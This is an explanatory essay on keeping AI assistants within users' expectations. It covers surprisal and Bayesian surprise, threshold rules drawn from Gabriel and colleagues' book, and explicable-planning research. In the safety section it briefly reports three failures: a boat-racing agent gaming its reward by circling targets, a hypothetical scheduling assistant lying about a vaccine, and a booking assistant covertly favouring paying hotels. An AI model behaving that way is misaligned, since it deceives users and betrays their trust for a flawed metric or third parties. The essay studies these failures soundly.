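# Acting within a user's expectations: avoiding surprise as a limit on what AI assistants do

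## Strategies, credences and surprise

AI assistants are computer programs that carry out instructions given in ordinary language. Early ones, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, handled a fairly narrow range of requests. Newer ones run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to produce text themselves, and they can also search the web, fill in forms, run commands and edit files. These assistants choose which steps to take and in what order, which makes them more useful but means that users may not know what will happen after they give an instruction. Researchers have proposed several limits on this freedom. One is that an assistant should avoid surprising its user by keeping away from courses of action that the user would think improbable.

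### From an instruction to a strategy

Even the simplest requests leave a lot open. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind and its co-authors, describes a user who asks for a restaurant table in the evening. The assistant asks about the cuisine, neighbourhood and time, and may also check the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web, offers some options, and finally fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's website. The user mentioned neither a calendar nor a web form. A calculator or a translation program performs its task in a predetermined way, but the restaurant request specifies little beyond the goal.

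A *strategy* is a sequence of actions that would carry out an instruction. Most instructions allow many strategies, partly because people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, and partly because they often don't know what the options are, which may be why they asked for help.

Gabriel and colleagues use the phrase *bounded autonomy* for the freedom an assistant should have to plan and act within the goals the user has set, without setting goals of its own. They mean this as an account of what assistants are for, and they allow that a malfunctioning one may stray outside it. But the bound applies only to goals. An assistant that wipes a photo library to free disk space is still pursuing the user's goal, in a way the user would probably hate. So bounded autonomy needs a further limit on means.

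Suppose a user types "free up space on my laptop". The user gives a probability of 0.70 to the assistant clearing the caches (temporary copies that programs keep for speed) and emptying the trash, 0.24 to it listing the large files for the user to review, 0.05 to it moving old photos to cloud storage, and 0.01 to it deleting old project folders. Philosophers call the probability that a person gives to something a *credence*. Here, the user has a credence for each strategy the assistant might use.

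These numbers are idealised. Hardly anyone has credences precise to two decimal places. The four numbers also add up to exactly 1, which leaves no room for a strategy the user has never thought of, such as reinstalling the operating system. A real user would either reserve some credence for unforeseen strategies or have formed no credence about them at all.

All four strategies serve the user's goal of freeing up space. If the project folders are large, a program that ranks strategies only by how many gigabytes they recover will put the deletion near the top, even though the user gives it the lowest credence.

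### Two senses of "expect"

Those credences are predictions, but "expect" has another use. In *The Ethics of Expectations*, the philosopher Rima Basu describes a teacher who expects the students to do the reading before class, believes that they won't, and plans the lesson accordingly. This is coherent because the teacher has a *normative expectation*, a view about what the students ought to do. Saying that you expect rain tomorrow but don't believe it will rain sounds like a contradiction, because expecting rain is a *predictive expectation*, a view about what will happen.

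Basu illustrates the difference between predictive and normative expectations with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a cart from a list while a detective follows, writing down what goes in. If the cart doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Predictive expectations resemble the detective's list, since a mismatch shows that the prediction was wrong. Normative expectations are closer to the shopper's list, since the fault lies with the conduct. Basu thinks they are more than wishes, though, because students have no particular reason to care what their teacher happens to desire. Basu also thinks that many everyday expectations are both predictive and normative. Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms relies on a similar distinction, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews'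 review of *Norms in the Wild* describes as one between empirical expectations, about how people do and will behave, and normative expectations.

What a user expects an assistant to do can easily differ from what the user thinks it ought to do. A user whose assistant has already emptied the trash three times without asking may be nearly certain that it will do so again, and still think it ought to ask. The 0.70 in the laptop example measures only what the user thinks will happen, not what the user thinks the assistant ought to do.

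### Surprisal

Once there are credences, there is a standard way of turning them into a measure of surprise. It comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. The *surprisal* of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave it beforehand:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An event with probability one half, such as a fair coin landing heads, has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another. For the laptop:

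| Strategy | User's credence | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear caches and trash | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| List large files for review | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| Move old photos to cloud storage | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| Delete old project folders | 0.01 | 6.6 |

On this measure, finding the project folders gone is more surprising than seeing a fair coin land heads six times in a row, but less surprising than seeing it land heads seven times. Surprisal grows without limit as credence approaches zero, so a strategy the user had ruled out altogether would be infinitely surprising.

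The measure is relative to a person. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, require any principled definition of surprise to reflect this. The same data may surprise one observer and not another, or surprise the same observer at one time and not at another. A system administrator who has watched this assistant work for a month will have different credences from someone who installed it this morning, so the same deletion will have a different surprisal for each.

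### Bayesian surprise

Surprisal is only one way to define surprise. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) count 18 mathematical definitions in the research on brains and behaviour, and report no consensus on which is right. Their opening example shows why. After a forecast of a warm morning, you open the curtains on fresh snow. You might be surprised because your prediction failed, or because you now have to trust the forecast less. Surprisal measures the failure of the prediction, while *Bayesian surprise* measures the change in trust, as the size of the change in belief that an event causes.

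Itti and Baldi define it as follows. The observer starts with credences over a set of hypotheses $M$ about how the world works. New data $D$ arrive, and Bayes' theorem turns the old credences $P(M)$ into new ones, $P(M|D)$. The surprise is the distance between the two, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures it:

$$\sum_M P(M|D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M|D)}{P(M)}$$

The laptop example shows how far Bayesian surprise can differ from surprisal. Suppose the user has credence 0.9 that the developer built the assistant to avoid irreversible steps, and 0.1 that the developer took no such care. A guarded assistant would delete old project folders 2 times in 1,000, and an unguarded one 82 times in 1,000. Weighted by the user's credences, these rates average to the 0.01 in the table. If the assistant deletes the folders, Bayes' theorem raises the user's credence that it is unguarded from 0.1 to 0.82,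 and the formula gives a Bayesian surprise of about 2.1 bits.

If both kinds of assistant move old photos to the cloud 50 times in 1,000, a move has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, because the user thought it improbable. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because the user learns nothing from it about which kind of assistant this is. Itti and Baldi likewise argue against treating every outlier as a surprise, because data that are improbable under each of two rival hypotheses may be almost no help in deciding which is true.

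There is some evidence that belief change attracts people's gaze. Itti and Baldi recorded the gaze of eight people watching video clips, and found that 72 per cent of gaze shifts landed on places with more than average Bayesian surprise. Where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot, the figure was 84 per cent. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze nearly 20 per cent better than the next-best measure, which detected outliers. A light that keeps blinking, for example, remains an outlier but almost immediately stops being surprising. But the surprise measure used only colour, orientation and motion in small patches of the image, and not what the viewers believed about the scene, so the result is hard to extend to a user's beliefs about software.

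### Surprise on the road

Road traffic is closer, since drivers constantly form expectations about what other agents will do. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström of the self-driving car company Waymo used a model that learns from real traffic to predict, moment by moment, a probability distribution over each nearby vehicle's future positions. They calculated surprisal from the probability that the forecast one second earlier had assigned to the vehicle's actual position. They calculated Bayesian surprise as the distance between two forecasts for the same future moment, one made two seconds before the other.

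They tried both on two recordings, one of a car that suddenly cut in front of its neighbour and one of a car that braked to a stop in the middle of a right turn. A measure of belief change, which compares forecasts, can register hard braking sooner because braking changes where a car will be before it much changes where the car is.

Bayesian surprise also has a flaw, since it can be high when nothing surprising has happened. If a car on the highway has its turn signal on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the signal off. Neither would startle anyone behind, but either will shift the forecast, and the formula counts that shift as surprise. The Waymo researchers therefore built a variant that counts only increases in the probability of outcomes that had looked unlikely before.

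Surprisal is also flawed because it stays above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs, as the braking case showed most plainly. In the laptop table, clearing the caches scores 0.5 bits, although the user thought it the most probable strategy. To fix this, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues subtract the surprisal of the most likely outcome, citing an earlier experiment by Macedo and others in which people were not at all surprised by the most expected of a set of events. With this correction, the four strategies score 0, 1.5, 3.8 and 6.1 bits, in the same order as before.

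The correction doesn't change how strategies rank, but it matters when a rule uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a user has no idea what the assistant will do and spreads credence evenly over a hundred strategies. Each has a credence of 0.01 and a surprisal of 6.6 bits, the same as deleting the project folders in the original example, so a rule that forbade anything above 6 bits would forbid all of them. The corrected score is zero for all hundred, which seems more accurate because the user had no particular expectation to violate.

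Surprisal also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. The Waymo researchers had to divide the road into bins before they could compute surprisal, and the smaller the bins, the larger the surprisal, without limit. Strategies have the same problem. If there were a hundred orders in which to clear the caches, splitting the 0.70 evenly among them would give each a credence of 0.007, less than the credence in deleting the project folders. Subtracting the likeliest outcome's surprisal helps when every option is split equally finely, but here only one is. The sensible response is to count two sequences of actions as different strategies only where the difference would matter to the user. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues see a similar need on the road, where an unexpected stop on a parallel street may surprise a driver but be irrelevant to the driving.

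The two recordings are a proof of concept. The researchers picked them because they contained surprising manoeuvres, and did not compare the scores with what the drivers involved reported feeling. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Dinparastdjadid (2023) suggests that avoiding surprise is important in general for AI safety and alignment with users. The mathematics also applies to assistants, but the source of the probabilities may not carry over. Waymo's model learns how vehicles move, and its forecast is used as a stand-in for what a driver expects. An assistant would need an estimate of what a particular user expects of the assistant itself.

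An assistant under this limit avoids surprising the user. In active inference, a theory of behaviour, an agent instead acts to minimise its own surprise. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) applies the theory to interface design.

### Four limits on the choice of strategy

There are four main positions on what should limit an assistant's choice of strategy. Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant should avoid strategies to which the user gives a low credence, or check with the user first. A second position favours *explicable* plans, which are close to what the user would expect given their *mental model*, their picture of what the assistant can do, what resources its actions use and what it is aiming at. The authorisation view limits the assistant to what the user has permitted, expressly or by implication, however likely or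 unlikely the user thought it. The fourth position is that an assistant should do nothing that leaves the user worse off, by the user's own beliefs, than some *baseline*, such as what would have happened had the assistant done nothing. All four can rule out deleting the project folders. Moving the old photos is a harder case, because a user might think it improbable and never have permitted it, yet be no worse off.

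## The case for avoiding surprise

The proposal comes from a chapter on definitions that Geoff Keeling and six co-authors wrote for the book by Gabriel and colleagues. They define an AI assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. Including expectations adds a constraint that the user never has to state. Someone who asks for more disk space hasn't mentioned project folders, but probably has a rough idea of what the assistant will do, and the assistant should stick to that.

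An assistant stays within a user's expectations by choosing actions that won't surprise the user, which means avoiding strategies the user thinks are unlikely. These expectations are predictions about what the assistant will do, so the criterion applies whether or not the user would approve of what it does.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, put the criterion in positive terms, saying that users should be able to recognise what the assistant did as something they would or could have done themselves. This differs slightly from avoiding surprise. A user may expect the assistant to run a disk-cleaning command that they couldn't have written themselves. The same user could easily delete the old project folders, but would be astonished to see the assistant do it.

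### Norms and check-ins

Gabriel and colleagues suggest two ways for an assistant to stay within a user's expectations. It can follow norms, so that its behaviour is consistent and predictable, and it can check in before doing something the user may not expect.

Norms work because users can learn them. If the assistant always starts with the caches and never touches documents, a user who has watched it a few times will predict both. Gabriel and colleagues expect these norms to change as users find out what the assistant can do and form informed preferences about what it should and shouldn't do. The criterion is about predictions, but normative expectations can shape those predictions by changing the norms. If a user decides that photos are off limits and the assistant then leaves them alone, the user will soon predict the behavior they prefer.

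Consistency matters more when the assistant can't get to know its user. The definition covers personal assistants, which serve one individual, assistants that a family or small business shares, and assistants that help any customer who opens an app. A customer-service assistant has little chance of estimating a stranger's credences, but it can do the same thing every time. When people share an assistant, their expectations may differ. If one parent gives a credence of 0.15 to the assistant moving old photos to the cloud and the other gives it 0.02, the move will surprise the second parent much more. The definition refers to "the user's" expectations and includes no rule for combining two people's. A cautious assistant would ask the second parent before moving the photos.

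Checking in lets an assistant use strategies that the user hasn't foreseen. Suppose the assistant discovers that two backup programs each keep a full copy of the same music library, and that removing one copy would free more space than anything the user had in mind. The user has never thought of this strategy, so they have no credence in it. Once the assistant has described it and the user has agreed, the user expects it and the assistant can go ahead. Gabriel and colleagues say that this leaves room for creativity, because the assistant may look for strategies the user would never have thought of, provided that it brings them within the user's expectations before acting. They also recommend checking in at key decision points during long tasks, so that the user can correct the assistant.

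A check-in therefore works by changing the user's credence and leaving the strategy as it was. But a bare announcement would change the credence just as well. If the assistant announces that it will delete the old project folders in ten seconds, the user's credence in the deletion jumps from 0.01 to nearly 1. The deletion is no longer improbable, but the user still loses the folders. A check-in is acceptable because the user can refuse. Gabriel and colleagues clearly intend this, since they describe the check-in as a way for users to correct the assistant, but the right to refuse doesn't follow from the aim of avoiding surprise and needs a separate justification.

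### Other interests

Gabriel and colleagues write that assistants ought "largely" to act in line with user expectations. They explain in a footnote that they include the qualifier because the interests of society and of developers also matter. For example, if a restaurant owner expects the assistant to post fake reviews of a rival, it might be right for the assistant to refuse, even though this would surprise the owner.

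In the book's chapter on value alignment, Gabriel and Keeling say an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits the user, when the user asks for the benefit, and in the way the user expects. An action the user expects can still do harm, as when an assistant empties the trash and deletes the only copy of a contract. Gabriel and Keeling add that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". They consider a sound relationship between assistant and user necessary for full alignment but not sufficient, because a user may want help with something that hurts other people.

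Some of the same authors, Manzini, Keeling and Gabriel, have since written about assistants in more openly moral terms. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) restates their view that relationships with AI agents should benefit users, respect their autonomy, show appropriate care and support their long-term flourishing. They take respect for autonomy to mean that users keep meaningful control over how deep and intense their interactions become, and that agents don't encourage excessive dependence. These standards go beyond the expectation criterion, since an assistant could meet that criterion perfectly and still encourage dependence. They are compatible with it, but they don't show whether the three would still define an assistant by its user's expectations.

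### Why expectations are part of the definition

Gabriel and colleagues put a limit on behaviour into their definition of an assistant. They still count an assistant that does surprising things as an assistant, though a bad one, as most people would. Their definition allows for this because it is *functional*, meaning that it describes what developers intend an assistant to do, rather than what it can do or does.

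They illustrate the difference with an email. Suppose an AI system sends an email that its user didn't expect. If we define an AI assistant as any system that performs tasks in line with its user's expectations, this system isn't an assistant, and the definition doesn't help anyone work out what went wrong. If we instead say that an assistant's function is to perform tasks in line with those expectations, the system is an assistant that has malfunctioned. Human roles work in much the same way. A sales assistant is supposed to recommend products to customers, but one who never does is still a sales assistant.

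With expectations written into the function, deleting the project folders is a malfunction, even though it serves the user's goal.

The definition is also *non-moralised*, in that it makes no reference to what is morally good or right. Gabriel and colleagues decided against defining an assistant's function as promoting the user's well-being or helping the user make better choices, because people reasonably disagree about how developers should design assistants and which goals assistants may pursue. Someone who cares most about the user's health and someone who cares most about the user's freedom to choose may never agree on whether an assistant should have ordered the dessert, but they could still agree that the user didn't expect it to.

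However, a definition can't show that surprising acts are bad. What counts as a malfunction depends on what the developers intended. If a company built a program only to recover as many gigabytes as possible, deleting the folders would not be a malfunction. Gabriel and colleagues openly say they constructed their definition to be useful, and they compare it to the way mathematicians replaced the everyday idea of chance with the precise concept of a probability measure. So the case for the criterion has to rest on what users gain from assistants built to meet it, and other chapters of the book provide material for that case.

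### Safety, control and trust

An assistant that can compare many plans will sometimes find one that no one wanted. In the chapter on safety, Gabriel and colleagues describe an assistant that predicts the consequences of many plans and carries out whichever does best on some metric. They consider this dangerous when the metric differs a lot from how people would judge the outcome, and when more money, energy or power would raise the score. Plans for acquiring those resources will then look attractive. Faulty metrics are common. In one well-known case, developers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to keep circling through the same targets without finishing the race.

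A limit based on expectations could stop some of these plans without anyone having to find the fault in the metric. Hardly anyone who asked a program to race a boat would have thought it likely to go round in circles. The user of the laptop doesn't need to explain why "gigabytes recovered" is a poor measure of success, because a credence of 0.01 is enough to rule out the deletion. This seems to me the best argument for the criterion, because people leave too many exclusions unsaid for any list of forbidden actions to be complete.

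This limit is only as reliable as the assistant's estimate of what the user expects. Gabriel and colleagues list "the way in which a user expects to be benefitted" among the complex concepts an assistant may be unable to represent. If the same flawed training taught the assistant both what to pursue and what its user expects, it could be wrong about both.

Some failures are also predictable. The safety chapter describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learns to book meetings in restaurants because its user likes them. When a pandemic comes, the user would rather stay away from restaurants, but the assistant keeps booking them and lies about how well a vaccine works to get the user to attend. The lie would surprise almost anyone, but the booking might not, since the assistant has always booked restaurants.

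Avoiding surprise also helps users stay in control. Gabriel and Keeling consider an assistant that learns what its user really values and helps the user make better choices. They worry that people who depend on it may benefit at the expense of their autonomy, because they no longer run their own lives. Under the expectation criterion, an assistant that knows a better way still has to tell the user before taking it.

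The chapter on relationships says that consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, gives it voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. Accepting the terms of service on the first day can't provide all the consent that a general-purpose assistant needs, because users can't foresee everything it might later do. An instruction such as "Free up space on my laptop" comes closer. It plausibly covers clearing the caches, which the user expected, but it is harder to see how it could cover something the user never thought of. Schiller and colleagues ask whether you will take responsibility for the decision or blame the machine if an assistant acts on a plan it made for you and something goes wrong. Taking responsibility is presumably easier if you knew what the assistant was going to do. But foreseeing an act is weaker than consenting to it, since people foresee many things they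 object to.

Another reason to avoid surprise is trust. Gabriel and colleagues use the term *competence trust* for a user's trust that an assistant can do what it is supposed to and won't do what the user doesn't expect. This trust can be out of date if a developer's update enables the assistant to make payments, or to imitate the user's voice on the telephone, while the user still has the older version in mind. Gabriel and colleagues warn that such changes could bypass the user's consent. An assistant that followed the expectation criterion would have to mention its new abilities before using them, because a user who didn't know about them would give almost no credence to their use.

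The criterion also applies to acts that the user never discovers. Gabriel and colleagues imagine someone who thinks of their assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit them, when it actually favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The user may enjoy the holiday and never feel surprised. But the assistant's choice still violates the criterion, because the user would have thought it unlikely that the assistant would choose hotels based on who had paid.

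Philosophers who distinguish trust from mere reliance would say that avoiding surprise supports only reliance. As Gabriel and colleagues report the distinction, relying on something means predicting its behaviour from its past performance, whereas trusting someone involves expectations about what their motives and commitments should be. An assistant that avoids surprising its user gives the user good reason to predict how it will behave, but it may still have been built to serve someone else.

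The criterion has a drawback, which comes up in the book's chapter on well-being when it discusses theories that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Gabriel and colleagues object that surprising things sometimes make people feel good, including things they didn't know they would appreciate. An assistant that asks before doing anything unexpected can still offer most of these by messaging the user first, but not those that depend on the user not knowing in advance, such as a surprise party.

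### A threshold rule

Gabriel and colleagues give no formula, and "improbable" could mean a credence below one half or below one in a thousand. The following rule is a reconstruction of their criterion and not something they propose. Let $P(s)$ be the user's credence that the assistant will use strategy $s$ after a given instruction, and let $t$ be a threshold:

$$\text{If } P(s) \ge t, \text{ use } s. \quad \text{If } P(s) < t, \text{ check in first.}$$

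At $t = 0.10$, a surprisal of about 3.3 bits, clearing the caches and trash (0.70) and listing the large files for review (0.24) both pass. The assistant would have to check in before moving the photos (0.05) or deleting the project folders (0.01). It would also have to check in about the duplicate music library if we assign zero credence to a strategy the user has never considered.

Expectations limit the assistant's choice of strategy but are not its goal, so it can choose among the strategies that pass by how useful they are. An assistant that aimed to be as unsurprising as possible would always clear the caches, because 0.70 is more than 0.24, even on a laptop whose caches were nearly empty.

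The threshold is hard to set because a credence doesn't measure what is at stake. At 0.01, the assistant can delete the project folders without asking. At 0.25, it has to ask before listing files for the user to review, even though listing them is already a way of asking. It would be sensible to use a low threshold for steps that the user can undo and a high one for steps that they can't, and Gabriel and colleagues do allow that acting within expectations means different things in different contexts. But choosing between them requires a separate judgement about possible harm.

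The rule can also permit an action because the user fears it. A user whose last assistant lost some files may think there is a 15% chance that the new one will delete the project folders, and the rule would then let it delete them without messaging the user.

### How finely to divide strategies

Another difficulty is that credences in separate strategies can't add up to more than 1, so at most $1/t$ strategies can reach the threshold $t$. If $t = 0.10$, at most ten can reach it, but there are far more than ten ways to do almost anything on a computer.

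Dividing actions too finely therefore undermines the threshold, just as it inflates surprisal. If the 0.70 is split among 20 equally likely orders of clearing the caches and trash, each order has a probability of 0.035. That is lower than the probability of moving the photos, so every order fails the threshold. The assistant would have to ask the user which cache to clear first, although none of the 20 orders would surprise anyone. Gabriel and colleagues want users to have a meaningful say in an assistant's decisions without being overtaxed, and questions like this would overtax them.

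Long plans cause the same problem. Suppose a user assigns each step of a plan a credence of 0.8, conditional on the steps before it. A plan of ten such steps has a credence of about 0.107 and just passes. With an eleventh step, the credence falls to about 0.086 and the plan fails, even though no single step was unlikely.

Applying the threshold to each step separately would let long plans through, but it would also allow outcomes the user thinks very unlikely. Suppose the user gives a credence of 0.25 to the assistant starting with a list of large files. Given the list, the user gives 0.20 to the assistant marking the old project folders as disposable, and given that, 0.20 to it deleting them without waiting for a review. Each step is above the 0.10 threshold, so the assistant could delete the folders without sending the user a message, even though the user's original credence in losing them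 was 0.01, the product of the three.

Grouping strategies as the user would, the repair suggested earlier for surprisal, also helps here. The 20 orders again count as one strategy, which passes. The three-step route to deleting the folders falls in the same group as every other route to deleting them, and that group fails with a credence of 0.01. The groups can also differ between users. Someone who keeps files in the trash that they may want back might divide the 0.70 into 0.62 for clearing only the caches and 0.08 for emptying the trash as well. The assistant would then have to check in before emptying the trash.

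The groups have to be the user's own, because a developer who could choose the descriptions could get almost any act past the threshold. If clearing the caches and deleting the project folders are both described as "removing files that are no longer needed", they form one strategy with a credence of 0.71. Everything passes under the description "freeing up space". The holiday bookings could also pass if they were described as booking a hotel, which the user certainly expected. The grouping has to follow the differences that matter to the user, and credences alone don't contain that information. An assistant therefore needs to know something about what matters to its user before it can tell what the user considers improbable.

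Another repair would avoid this by comparing each strategy's surprisal with the average. The average, which information theorists call *entropy*, weights each surprisal by its credence:

$$H = -\sum_s P(s)\,\log_2 P(s)$$

The average surprisal of the four original strategies is 1.1 bits. Splitting the first strategy into 20 sequences raises the average to 4.2 bits, because the user is much less certain which sequence will occur. The table gives each strategy's surprisal minus the average, in bits.

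| Strategy | Before the division | After the division |
|---|---|---|
| Clear caches and trash (after: any one order) | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| List large files for review | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| Move old photos to cloud storage | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Delete old project folders | +5.5 | +2.5 |

Suppose the assistant may do anything whose surprisal is no more than 2 bits above the average. Before the division, this rule allows the same actions as the threshold of 0.10. After the division, the assistant can correctly clear the caches in any order and must still ask about the project folders, but it can now also move the photos without asking. No other allowance would help, because the photo move has a lower surprisal than any of the 20 orders for clearing the caches, so a limit strict enough to block it would block them too. Subtracting the same number from every surprisal can't change their ranking, and the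 division had already wrongly ranked the photo move as less surprising than each of those orders.

Comparing a strategy's surprisal with the average works better for a user who spreads credence evenly over a hundred strategies. Every strategy's surprisal then equals the average, so none stands out. Subtracting the likeliest outcome's surprisal gives the same result. Gabriel and colleagues treat "improbable" and "surprising" as going together, but each of these strategies is improbable without being surprising.

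The arguments from control and consent count against letting the assistant pick any of the hundred strategies, even though none would shock the user, because a user who has no idea what will happen hasn't accepted any particular outcome. When the strategies differ in ways the user would care about, the assistant should ask, and one question may be enough. The most defensible version of the rule therefore keeps a fixed threshold and applies it to strategies grouped as the user would group them.

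## The case for planning around the user's mental model

Under the threshold rule, a strategy either passes or requires a check-in. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies programs for working out sequences of actions, instead treat a departure from what the user expects as a penalty. A program can calculate this penalty and weigh it against other factors, such as time or fuel use, so an unexpected plan can still be the best choice if it saves enough elsewhere.

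Much of this work comes from a group at Arizona State University, and most of it concerns robots. Its central term is *explicability*, which means how closely a plan matches what the user would expect based on their mental model.

### Two models of one task

A planning program works from a model of its task, which lists the facts that may hold in the world and the actions the program can take. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can take it, as well as effects and a cost. Deleting a folder, for example, has the precondition that the folder exists, the effect that it no longer exists, and a cost of perhaps two seconds. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and an *optimal* plan has the lowest total cost.

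Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, add a second model. The robot plans with its own model, $M_R$. The person watching has a mental model of the robot, $M_H$, which consists of the actions they think it can take and what they think each action requires, achieves and costs. A self-driving car with better sensors and steering than any human driver might change lanes in sharp, calculated moves. A passenger who assumes the car has a human driver's abilities may find this reckless, even though it is optimal in the car's model.

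An explicable plan, on their definition, reaches the goal while minimising

$$c(\pi_R) + \delta(\pi_R, \pi_H)$$

where $\pi_R$ is the robot's plan, $c$ is its cost, $\pi_H$ is the plan the person expects, and $\delta$ is the distance between the two plans. The robot can't simply carry out $\pi_H$, because the person may expect something that the robot can't do or can do only at great expense.

In a slightly earlier paper, *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) multiply the distance by a weight $\alpha$, which sets how much meeting expectations counts relative to saving effort. They imagine a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may take the least effort if the robot has trouble moving around.

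The weight $\alpha$ can change which plan the assistant chooses. Suppose that deleting the old project folders takes the laptop assistant 1 minute and is at a distance of 0.9 from the expected plan, while clearing the caches takes 3 minutes and is at a distance of 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the deletion totals 1.9 and clearing the caches totals 3, so the assistant deletes the folders. With $\alpha = 5$, the deletion totals 5.5, so the assistant clears the caches instead. The two plans tie at a weight of about 2.2.

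Whatever the weight, a large enough saving will outweigh the deletion. This trade-off works well for small departures, such as an unusual but faster way of clearing the caches. It protects poorly against an unexpected plan that does serious damage, unless the developer also counts the user's losses against the plan.

### Measuring the distance from the expected plan

To turn their definition into a program, Kulkarni and colleagues need to know what the person expects. They assume the person expects a plan that would be optimal if the robot matched the person's mental model of it. There may be several such plans, and the program compares the robot's plan with the closest one.

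It measures closeness in three ways. The *action distance* looks at which actions the two plans contain. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of actions in a plan, then

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi_R) \cap A(\pi_H)|}{|A(\pi_R) \cup A(\pi_H)|}$$

If the robot's plan contains the actions {a, b, c, d} and the expected plan contains {a, b, e}, they share two of the five distinct actions, so the distance is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common.

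Comparing plans by the actions they contain deals with two of the threshold rule's difficulties. If the same caches can be cleared in twenty different orders, all twenty plans contain the same actions, so the distance between any two is zero and the assistant has no reason to ask which one the user had in mind. A plan also doesn't become distant just by being long. If two plans each have eleven different actions and share ten of them, the distance is 1 − 10/12, or about 0.17.

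But the order sometimes matters. In the simulation Kulkarni and colleagues used, changing lanes takes three small sideways moves, and a driver should signal first. If a car makes the three moves and then signals, the action distance is zero because the car has performed exactly the expected actions.

The *state-sequence distance* can detect the late signal. It compares the state of the world after each step of one plan with the state after the same step of the other:

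$$\delta_S = \frac{d(r_1, h_1) + \dots + d(r_m, h_m) + (n - m)}{n}$$

Here $r_k$ and $h_k$ are the states after step $k$ of the robot's plan and of the expected plan, $n$ is the length of the longer plan and $m$ the length of the shorter. The distance $d$ between two states is one minus the share of facts they have in common, and each step with no counterpart in the shorter plan adds 1. Suppose we describe each state only by the car's position and whether the indicator is on. If the car signals last, its state shares no facts with the expected state after each of the first three steps and is identical to it after the fourth, so the distance between the plans is 3/4.

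The third measure, the *causal-link distance*, is based on how one action prepares for the next. If one step produces a list of large files and the next step shows that list to the user, the list links the two steps. The formula is the same as the one for action distance, with links in place of actions.

None of these distances measures how odd a plan looks to people, so Kulkarni and colleagues had volunteers watch plans and label each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the fraction of its actions labelled explicable. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the score from the three distances. The best fit came from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in scores for the simulated car and 75 per cent for a delivery robot.

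The program then searches for a plan by repeatedly extending the partial plan with the best predicted score. It can't stop at the first complete plan it finds, because extending a plan can raise or lower its score. For example, a car that turns left and parks has done two explicable things, but its score falls if it then switches on its left indicator. The search therefore continues until it has covered every plan below a fixed cost limit. This means the program looks for the most explicable plan within that limit, rather than minimising the sum in the definition.

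### The car and the delivery robot

For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues recruited 20 licensed drivers, who labelled 40 plans for 16 driving problems. Each plan went to four drivers, but one driver rated one plan too few, leaving 159 labelled examples. The drivers also answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave. The researchers built the mental model from the majority answers and left out two questions on which the drivers were divided. All 20 drivers wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, and 16 wanted it to stay in the centre of its lane otherwise.

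They then tested the program on 13 other problems, and ten people labelled the results. On all 13, the program's explicable plans scored higher than the most efficient plans. In six cases the explicable plan was just as efficient, and in seven it was less efficient.

The second study used a real robot that carried parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. The most efficient plan was often to carry a device and a cup together, which risked spilling the drink on the device. The explicable plan was to make separate trips. Nine people labelled pictures of the robot's steps in eight new problems, and again gave the explicable plans higher scores, although all of these plans were less efficient. Plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices scored lowest.

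These results show that the program can find plans that people label as explicable, but not that people were reacting to broken predictions. The drivers were asked what the car *should* do, so their answers recorded normative expectations, whereas the definition refers to the plan a person expects to see. For the delivery robot, an expert wrote the mental model and heavily penalized actions that could damage the goods. People may have marked down the shared tray because they didn't expect the robot to use it, or because they didn't want coffee spilled on a laptop.

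That ambiguity helps the approach in one way. A modeller could give the deletion of project folders a high cost in $M_H$, which would put deletion far from every expected plan. But the protection would come from the modeller's judgement about harm rather than from an estimate of how likely the user thinks the deletion is.

### Learning how people read a plan

Zhang and colleagues use a program that learns how people interpret a robot's plan as they watch it, instead of writing down a mental model. They argue that a person's understanding of a robot is hidden and may take a quite different form from the robot's own model.

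They assume that people make sense of a series of actions by working out which larger task each action serves. In one example, a rover has to collect boxes, store them and observe certain places. A viewer who sees the rover pick up a box near the storage area labels that action "collect" and predicts that "store" will come next. If the rover then goes somewhere else and comes straight back, the viewer can't connect the return trip with any task and leaves it unlabelled. The *explicability* of a plan is the share of its actions that have a label. Its *predictability* is, roughly, the share of actions at which the viewer correctly foresaw the next task. The program learns to imitate the viewer's labels using a conditional random field, a statistical method for labelling items in a sequence.

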